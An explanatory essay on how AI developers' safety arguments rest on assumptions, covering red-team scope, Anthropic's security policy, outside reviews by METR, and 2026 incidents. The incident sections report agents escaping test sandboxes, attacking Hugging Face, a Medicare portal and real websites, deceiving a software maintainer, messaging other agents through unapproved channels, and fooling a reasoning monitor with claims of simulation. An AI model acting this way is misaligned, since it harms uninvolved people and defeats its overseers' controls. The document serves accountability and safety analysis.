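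The covert platform's operator used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse, as FAR.AI expects attackers to do. Claude's developer can fairly say that its safeguards worked, but to argue that they lowered the total risk, it would also have to make assumptions about every other model the attacker could use.

### Users in distress and long conversations

More than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Some of them will be seriously unwell. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

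OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare". Platformer, a technology newsletter, multiplied the percentages by ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Both descriptions are fair, but the headcount is more useful for a safety argument, which has to address the number of people harmed. The percentages are OpenAI's own estimates, and it warns that they could change significantly, partly because a detector for something so rare will flag many people who are fine.

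Unwell users become a bigger problem if safeguards are weakest in the conversations where those users need them most. In August 2025, the month Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over the teenager's suicide, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges". ChatGPT might point someone to a helpline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that its training should have prevented.

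People in distress probably also tend to have longer conversations. If so, both assumptions fail for the same users. A developer that tested distressed users in short conversations and healthy users in long ones could get good results from both tests and still miss the dangerous case of a distressed user in a long conversation.

OpenAI has since reported progress. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Outside clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time in such reviews. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm in long conversations. It also describes a system of short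 notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, because a request can look harmless without a record of what the user wrote the day before. OpenAI still calls the problem a difficult, long-term challenge.

Protecting against the minority makes a model less useful to everyone else. Bayoumi and colleagues' layered defence raised wrongful refusals of safe requests from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The safe requests they tested were worded to look harmful, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. Even so, a developer that assumes its users are honest and healthy may do so for those users' benefit as well as its own.

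### When is an assumption unrealistic?

An assumption can be false without being unreasonable. In 2026, after its tests missed unwanted behavior in an internal model, OpenAI wrote that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. Some false assumptions make a safety argument stronger. Dziemian and colleagues gave their contestants more information than real attackers have, so a model that did well in the contest should do at least as well against the same attack in real life.

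A workable test has to separate simplifications that leave the conclusion standing from those that produce it. The evidence above suggests using three things: how often the assumption fails, how bad the result is when it does, and what the developer knew at the time. The first two fit in one line:

added harm = n × q × (h₁ − h₀)

Here n is the number of users, q is the share of them for whom the assumption is false, and h₁ and h₀ are the expected harm per user when it is false and when it is true. The developer has normally left a margin between the harm it estimates and the most it will accept. The assumption is unrealistic if the added harm exceeds that margin, because a more accurate assumption would have changed the decision. Otherwise, it is a simplification.

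Suppose a company tests a chatbot on healthy users, expects two serious failures a week, and will accept ten. It has 20 million weekly users, of whom 0.15%, or 30,000, are at risk of suicide. If the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in a thousand of them each week, that adds 30 failures, and the company should not have released it. With one million users, it would add only 1.5 failures a week, and assuming healthy users would barely weaken the safety argument. An assumption that was reasonable for a small trial can become unrealistic just because the product gains users.

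The fairest values of q and h₁ to use are the ones the developer had reason to believe when it made the decision, given what it knew and what it could have learned from its own records or an easy test. Using the true values, discovered after an accident, would mean condemning developers for things nobody could have foreseen, while using whatever they happened to believe would reward them for not looking.

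By this standard, relying on static attacks is now unrealistic for any claim about severe harm. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers learned this from image-recognition systems years earlier. Adaptive testing can also take little compute. Bayoumi and colleagues' eight full adaptive tests took about 165 hours in total on one consumer graphics card. Static tests may still be good enough for a customer-service bot whose worst likely failure is a rude reply.

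Long conversations are a clearer case, at least from 26 August 2025, when OpenAI published what it knew about them. Judging an earlier harm would require establishing when the company found out. OpenAI wrote only that it had "learned over time". It would have had records of long conversations to examine before that date.

Anthropic's biology filter shows that an assumption can become unrealistic even if the users stay the same. Tests of its 2025 models showed that they could not meaningfully help an expert with dangerous research, so a filter aimed at novices missed little that mattered. As the models improved, Anthropic decided that it could no longer give the same assurance, and it released later models, notably Fable 5, with wider restrictions on biology.

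The hardest quantity to estimate is q for attackers, because it rises as they find and share weaknesses. A developer that can't tell whether the added harm is within its margin can keep n small until it knows more. OpenAI did this with the internal model that misbehaved. It had restricted access to the model and was monitoring its use, so it could pause the model, write new tests based on what had gone wrong, and strengthen the safeguards before letting people use it again.

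## Who decides what red teams may test, and who answers for what they leave out?

Before a red team starts work, the developer usually decides which attackers it may imitate, which systems it may touch and which failures will count. A pass means that the safeguards handled what fell within those limits, and people who hear only about the pass may not know the limits existed.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025, it was unusually open about what they covered. The safeguards addressed only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and within that they targeted universal jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote that they did not aim to stop narrower jailbreaks, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula for sarin. If a red team had obtained the formula, it would not have counted as a failure of the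 safeguards. That seems sensible, since the formula alone does little to help anyone build a weapon. But getting help with ransomware would not have counted either, even though ransomware does plenty of harm, because Anthropic had reserved these measures for the worst weapons.

### Good and bad reasons for a limit

Some limits on testing are unavoidable. Skilled testers are expensive, and a team that tries to test everything won't test anything thoroughly. A developer can let testers attack its own computers, but it can't legally authorize them to break into a supplier's. Tests can also hurt people who never agreed to take part, as when a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing in July 2026 submitted malicious code to a real software project.

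The developer decides which attacks red teams may test, and it also knows better than anyone where its system is weak. It can leave out the attacks it expects to succeed and still describe the test accurately. To judge an exclusion, an outsider would want to know the developer's reason for it and whether the developer made it before or after learning how the system would perform. The developer may say that an attacker would gain little from its model, which evidence can support or refute. It may instead say that it can't stop the attacker. Even if that is true, the risk remains and somebody has to accept it.

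A developer that says in writing that it won't defend against a certain kind of attacker has proved that it foresaw that attacker. Blame depends largely on foresight, so a written exclusion is a poor defence against a victim who never agreed to it. It is still better than silence, because customers and regulators can read it and object. If critics punish written exclusions more harshly than unwritten ones, developers will learn to be vague about what they exclude.

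### The argument over insiders

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In 2025 it was organised around levels of protection. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) combined the measures against misuse described above with a security standard meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, and both parts were limited in scope.

| Part of ASL-3 | Covered | Left out | Reason given |
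|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of misuse | CBRN weapons | Everything else | These are the most dangerous weapons |
| Jailbreaks | Universal ones | Narrower ones, single common facts | The worry is extended help with a whole weapons project |
| Outside thieves | Activists, criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, untargeted state hacking | States that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten groups with similar means | The model should not add much to the harm they can do |
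| Insiders | Those without access to systems that process weights | Those who have such access or can request it | Stealing weights is not how amateurs would get dangerous help |

The last row dates from 14 May 2025, when version 2.2 of the policy changed a footnote. The earlier wording had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its change log as "a minor revision". "Sophisticated" referred to a person's access, not skill. Eight days after the change, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time.

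Critics said Anthropic had weakened its security standard just before it had to meet it. They did not know how many employees had the relevant access, but suspected that it was a large share of the technical staff. Criminal hackers often break in through an employee's account, so a company that is poorly protected against its own staff may also be poorly protected against the criminal groups its standard still covers. Some critics wondered whether Anthropic had changed the rule because it could not meet it. The dates fit that suspicion but don't prove it. Anthropic might have met the old standard by temporary means, or decided that the old footnote promised more than it had intended. It also published the change with a marked-up copy, and it had not yet determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3.

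The main disagreement was about whether stolen model weights would reach amateurs. Anthropic argued that an amateur who wants a weapon is unlikely to get the weights through one of its engineers. Critics answered that a thief might take them for commercial reasons and the copies might then spread to amateurs. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The critics' argument gets stronger as models become more valuable.

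The dispute returned in November 2025, this time over people who don't work for Anthropic. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025), who runs the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Claude runs in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at any of these companies could order that a corporate espionage team be given "virtually unlimited physical access" to machines holding the weights. Such teams were on Anthropic's list of attackers, so Habryka concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy, though he did not think the choice especially reckless. He estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider such an attempt worth the risk within a year.

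Anthropic staff gave two answers. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote, "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments". The other, which Habryka credits to "Holden" (evidently Holden Karnofsky), was that the threat was "out of scope for our RSP" because of the May footnote. Karnofsky also doubted that cloud companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners. Clinton later told Habryka that the May update dealt with his concern.

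The two answers can both be true, because the standard could apply to every machine in every data centre and still leave out certain people who work near the machines. Karnofsky thought that few people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that the rest remained in scope. But the footnote used a broader phrase, access to "systems that process model weights", and Habryka argued that executives at a data-centre company plainly have such access. He had asked between five and fifteen people, and none had read "insider" to include a supplier's staff. The policy's wording supports his reading, since it listed "internal employees" separately from corporate espionage teams. Karnofsky was unconvinced, but said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the point.

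The amount of risk left out depends heavily on the size of the excluded group. Habryka had understood the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people, and estimated that the broad reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. If each excluded person had a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year (an invented figure), 75 people would add less than 0.1% to the yearly risk of theft, and 2,500 would add about 2.5%. If the attackers on the list pose a 1% risk, Anthropic could truthfully report 1% in both cases, even though the excluded people would pose the greater risk in the second.

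If a cloud executive had stolen the weights, the executive would have been to blame, but Anthropic would still have had to explain why readers of its policy thought they were protected against exactly that. An author who uses a common word in an uncommon sense in a document meant to reassure the public should be held responsible for the misunderstanding.

### What the policy provides now

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy matched each level of capability with required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new one relies on published Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals, and published Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from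 all of the company's deployed models. Version 3.2, from April, lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires the Trust to approve the reviewers.

Under the old policy, the drafters decided which attackers to leave off the list. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues for its scope more explicitly. Its case on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) includes the claim that "threat modeling is sufficient", followed by sections on limitations and out-of-scope considerations. A reviewer can now challenge the choice of threats as a weak claim in the argument.

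However, the company still judges whether its own argument succeeds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that although Anthropic promises a good argument, "They decide what is a good argument." The Trust's new powers partly address this by giving a body other than management some control over who checks the work, but they don't oblige the company to act on what a reviewer finds.

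The rewrite also doesn't remove responsibility for the old promises. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust* argues that a company should answer for making promises it was bound to break, even when breaking them is right. It quotes Habryka calling the old policy "obviously unworkable". Holding the company responsible seems fair. Anyone who trusted Anthropic in 2025 because of its list of attackers relied on the list as published, and learning later that it was impractical would not have helped them.

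### Testers without an invitation

Outsiders also test models on their own initiative, and a developer influences what they look for through its bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws. Companies disagree about whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw. When OpenAI opened its bounty in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks, explaining that model safety problems are rarely discrete bugs that an engineer can fix directly. Google also excluded them when it launched a bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It preferred users to report harmful content through the product itself, because those reports include the technical context its staff need. It did offer to pay for reports of some prompt injections, if the planted instructions had a real effect on security, such as unlocking someone's front door.

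Anthropic took a different view in 2025 and ran a bounty for jailbreaks of the classifiers that guard against CBRN misuse. It said it could use the jailbreaks it discovered to generate similar examples and train a new classifier on them. OpenAI moved some way in the same direction that July, when it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on a set of biology questions. The objection that jailbreaks can't be fixed one at a time is therefore a weak reason to pay for none, though it is a reason to pay only for the serious, reusable ones.

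A bounty can exclude a test without forbidding it, but a tester who runs it anyway may lose their account or receive a lawyer's letter, because the terms of service usually ban attempts to get round safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, proposes two protections. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith safety researchers who follow disclosure rules. Under a technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the research, and might let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualifies.

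The second proposal is harder for companies to accept, because a careful researcher and a careful criminal can send the same messages. Letting a trusted body decide which testers to protect would help, and would stop developers from choosing their own critics, though it would slow down testers who have no institution behind them. A developer that rejects both protections makes it harder for outsiders to discover that its assumptions are false, so it would have a weak excuse if one later failed and it said nobody had warned it.

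### What an outside reviewer can find out

An invited reviewer can expose assumptions that no outside attacker would see. In 2025 Anthropic argued in a report that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, to check the argument. METR agreed that the risk was low in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

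METR first wrote down the assumptions it expected its assessment to depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each one. The assumptions about capability were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would hide an ability, and that the model had no surprising features unknown to METR. Others concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic's argument relied on this reasoning as a sign of what the model was trying to do, so METR asked whether training had ever penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. A model trained that way might keep the intentions and stop mentioning them. Finally, METR included catch-all items, such as whether Anthropic knew anything else that researchers would consider essential.

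Anthropic first answered that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The episode is useful because nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest. The company had been wrong about its own training, on a point its safety argument depended on, and discovered this because METR followed up.

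METR also arranged to check the answers against what employees believed by interviewing staff who had not seen the company's responses, but it had managed only one interview by the time of publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies, though a single interview is weak evidence. The public can't check the answers because METR could not publish them. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

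METR's review covered sabotage but left out other risks, such as help for novices who want biological weapons. Within that scope, METR's criticism led to changes in the document. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them.

Later reviews were more critical of the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its claim, made that February, that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. A badly supported conclusion can still be true, so a reader who only wants to know whether the model is dangerous may overlook the lack of support. It matters for responsibility, though, because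 a developer that reaches a true conclusion without adequate support is right partly by luck.

The same difference appears in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published on 20 October. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The reassurance therefore depends on the assumption that the models' capabilities are limited, and Anthropic is working to make its models more capable. By 5 November, METR had concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated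 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The terms of access limit what a reviewer can find and what it may publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, though it removed nothing. The November review had better terms: Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, a few days before the first of these two reviews, announced that Anthropic was giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said Anthropic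 could not share all its safety information publicly because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

Even with generous access, an evaluator can't test a vague claim. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that can be "cleanly verified or falsified". An evaluator in this position is giving an expert opinion, so it should be responsible for the quality of its reasoning and for saying plainly what it took on trust. The developer should be responsible for any false information it provides, unless the evaluator had an obvious way to check it and didn't.

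### Employees who talk to evaluators

METR's follow-up question in 2025 worked because Anthropic employees investigated it and reported an answer that weakened the company's case. A dispute at OpenAI has since raised doubts about how safe it is for employees to do such work. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR when the company let METR investigate how its agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

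Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his dismissal was how he communicated with METR. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who was also involved in the investigation, wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email. She said she had been given the access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it.

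OpenAI says that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It told NPR for *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that they had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

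The two accounts differ most on whether there were clear rules to break. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI had given no further details when the dispute became public, so outsiders could not tell whether the researchers had broken an established rule or misjudged an unsettled one. OpenAI has legitimate secrets, and inviting an evaluator in does not entitle employees to share whatever they like. But an employer that asks employees to be open with an investigator needs to tell them beforehand what to withhold. Otherwise, cautious employees will protect themselves by saying less, and the evaluator won't know what it has missed.

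The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to set out how employees may work with them. OpenAI says it agrees with the recommendations and remains committed to bringing in evaluators. Any rules it writes for employees will in effect help set the scope of every future review, because they will determine which questions employees feel free to answer.

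## Who was responsible when AI agents under test reached real targets in 2026?

In several episodes in 2026, AI agents under test got into, or tried to get into, systems belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test. The Hugging Face investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on concerned one of these episodes. The agents were running without some or all of the safeguards that protect the public, usually because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". A test therefore needs its own safety argument, and each of these tests relied on an assumption that turned out to be false.

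| Incident | False assumption | Who made it | Who could have checked | Who accepted fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July | Agents with open internet access would not use it against real people | The institute | The institute | The institute for the set-up, Anthropic for its model's conduct |
| Irregular, from January | The test machines had no internet access | Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI | All three | Mainly Anthropic |
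| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's test environment was sealed | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Medicare portal, June | An agent with a harmless research task would stay within public sources | OpenAI, apparently | OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly for the late warning |

### An open connection at the UK AI Security Institute

In late July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a capture-the-flag exercise 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* records that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst sequence, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI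 found no resulting harm.

The agents could reach real targets without breaking out of anything, because AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a real attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. It had considered the risk acceptable for earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Anthropic's biology filter had gone out of date in the same way.

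AISI could have checked this assumption itself. It already used finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, so it could have used a safer arrangement here. It also had no monitoring dedicated to watching the runs in real time. Its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

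The instructions had gaps too. OpenAI (2026) explains that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and put several systems off limits, but did not say how they could use the open internet. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, reports OpenAI as saying that the prompt forbade what its model did, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI wrote. Schneier, in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, read the published prompt and concluded that the models had "found loopholes in the rules". He may be right about the wording, but a person hired to attack a simulated network would hardly take a missing rule as permission to deceive a stranger.

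In an October follow-up, AISI (2026) addressed the environment and the model separately. It says that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected". By that standard, AISI can't blame a containment failure on the model.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though these were particularly prominent in Mythos 5.

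Anthropic's position also changed. Its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", which suggested that the problem was with testing. By October the company was examining its own product. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. The company called the behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

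### The test machines at Irregular

Irregular builds and helps run hacking tests for AI developers. In its prompts for these tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were online without either company knowing, because of what Anthropic describes as "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner".

The false statement was worse than no statement, because it gave a model that accepted it a reason to treat everything it reached as part of the exercise. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed and ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped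 when it concluded that the target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the activity themselves.

Anthropic found these incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. That review missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The assumption had therefore been false at times for about six months before anyone at either company noticed.

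OpenAI was also a customer of Irregular, which told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be isolated, and that one had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI attributes this to a misconfigured testing environment and does not say that it should have caught the error itself. But it promises to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers and sets expectations for isolation and monitoring, all of which a careful customer would have settled beforehand. It adds that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other labs, which it does not name. Anthropic had published its own account five days earlier.

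Irregular has said much less. It told Axios that its investigation was continuing and that it appreciated Anthropic's "collaboration and transparency". OpenAI says Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and began writing a white paper on containment. Most of what is public about the misunderstanding comes from Irregular's customers, which is a poor basis for judging how much Irregular was at fault.

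Anthropic went furthest in accepting responsibility, writing that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That phrase applies only to the fixes, and Anthropic links it to the "blameless postmortem", an engineering practice of looking for causes without assigning fault. The company also lists several checks that might have prevented the incidents, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live. It says that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

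A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledged that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It also said that the company's "internal security posture was not a contributing factor". Both statements can be true only if checking a contractor's work doesn't count as internal security.

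In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that connects a model to the test). It withdrew this judgement in September because the judgement had relied on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers had since rerun the models from partway through the incidents with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour until that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal model carried on attacking in most reruns, so its decision to stop in the original incident may have been luck.

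A better prompt would therefore probably have prevented much of what Opus 4.7 did, but less of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic now asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The agent is then required to stay offline even if somebody leaves the connection open, which would have made the old claim false.

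### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI could not blame a contractor for the intrusion into Hugging Face, because it was running its own hacking tests on its own infrastructure, in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. The models had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internet-connected internal service for installing software. In July, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained credentials and some private data.

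OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company had warnings that its sandbox might not contain the agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out the software service. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message channel or understand its significance. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing, with agents back online by 8 July. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and could not have known which flaw the agents would use next, but some of its staff had known for about six weeks that agents could get past the boundary.

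OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought and might have stopped the intrusion. It was already using them on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

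OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to it. This is the clearest admission in the four cases, perhaps because OpenAI had chosen the task, built the environment and trained the model.

### The Medicare portal

Mitchell (2026) reports in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the OpenAI agent behind the breach was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines, not a hacking test. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI said that the agent reached aggregate statistics and file names, and that there was no sign it had reached patients' personal details.

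The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Removing safeguards in a hacking test helps measure what the model can do, but that reason does not obviously apply to research on medicines. OpenAI seems to have assumed that a harmless task did not need strong containment. The portal's weakness contributed to the breach, but Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, had not agreed to take part in a test.

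Most of the public anger concerned how long OpenAI took to tell anyone. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 92 days after it happened:

- For up to 54 days, OpenAI had no record of the incident. Its security team had documented it by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs.
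- For at least 29 more days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public.
- For the last nine days, the news was making its way through the government. Services Australia's staff did not see the email until the following afternoon.

OpenAI was responsible for the first two periods and the Australian government for the third. The 29 days are the hardest to defend. Anthropic, by comparison, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying its first three incidents.

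The form of the warning was also a problem. The email reported a "security vulnerability" as an outside researcher might report a fault in someone else's website, although OpenAI's own agent had exploited it. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October. Kwon said that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and that it would have been more appropriate to tell government officials directly.

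Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In November he called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. Existing criminal law may secure no more than an apology in such cases. Discussing the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents, the law firm Sparke Helmore notes that Australia's computer offences require proof of intent, which could be difficult if a model acted on its own. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform, including a possible "failure to prevent" offence.

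### Which explanation fits best?

People have blamed these incidents on the model's conduct, the test's design, the contractor, and the developer's oversight, and all four explanations can be partly right.

The AISI figures are the best evidence that the choice of model mattered. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs, so an open connection alone was not enough to cause the behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, because some agents found and used things that earlier ones had left online, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to do much. But in Anthropic's simulated test modelled on one of its own incidents, Mythos 5 was also more willing to take a severely harmful action, doing so about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

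A model can't pay compensation or put anything right, so blame for its conduct falls on the company that trained it. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told Cai that the AISI incident suggested Anthropic "does not have as good a handle on their models as they think". Anthropic's September assessment largely supports this. The company's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

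An agent trained to persist is more likely to try forbidden means when it can't succeed by permitted ones. In the test behind the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message channel. Some of AISI's runs included the wrong instructions, which made the exercise look impossible within the rules. Two of the Anthropic incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching its intended target. Whoever sets a task should therefore confirm that it has a permitted solution, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do. The lack of a permitted solution can't be the whole explanation, however, since some of AISI's agents misbehaved even with the right instructions.

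Of the possible causes, the contractor's error explains the least. The incidents on Irregular's machines would not have happened without its misconfiguration, which affected at least two customers, and this suggests that the fault lay in Irregular's set-up. But both customers had failed to discover the misconfiguration, and the other three incidents involved no contractor of this kind.

All four cases involved poor oversight, if that includes AISI's oversight of its own tests. Nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agents in time. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. But another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's insistent claims that everything was simulated.

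### When each party relies on another

AISI left out explicit limits partly because developers train their models to behave well. Anthropic considered it safe to run its models without filters as long as the test environment contained them. Each position is reasonable alone. But if a tester relies on the model's training and the developer relies on the tester's containment, each safety argument depends on a safeguard that the other party treated as a backup.

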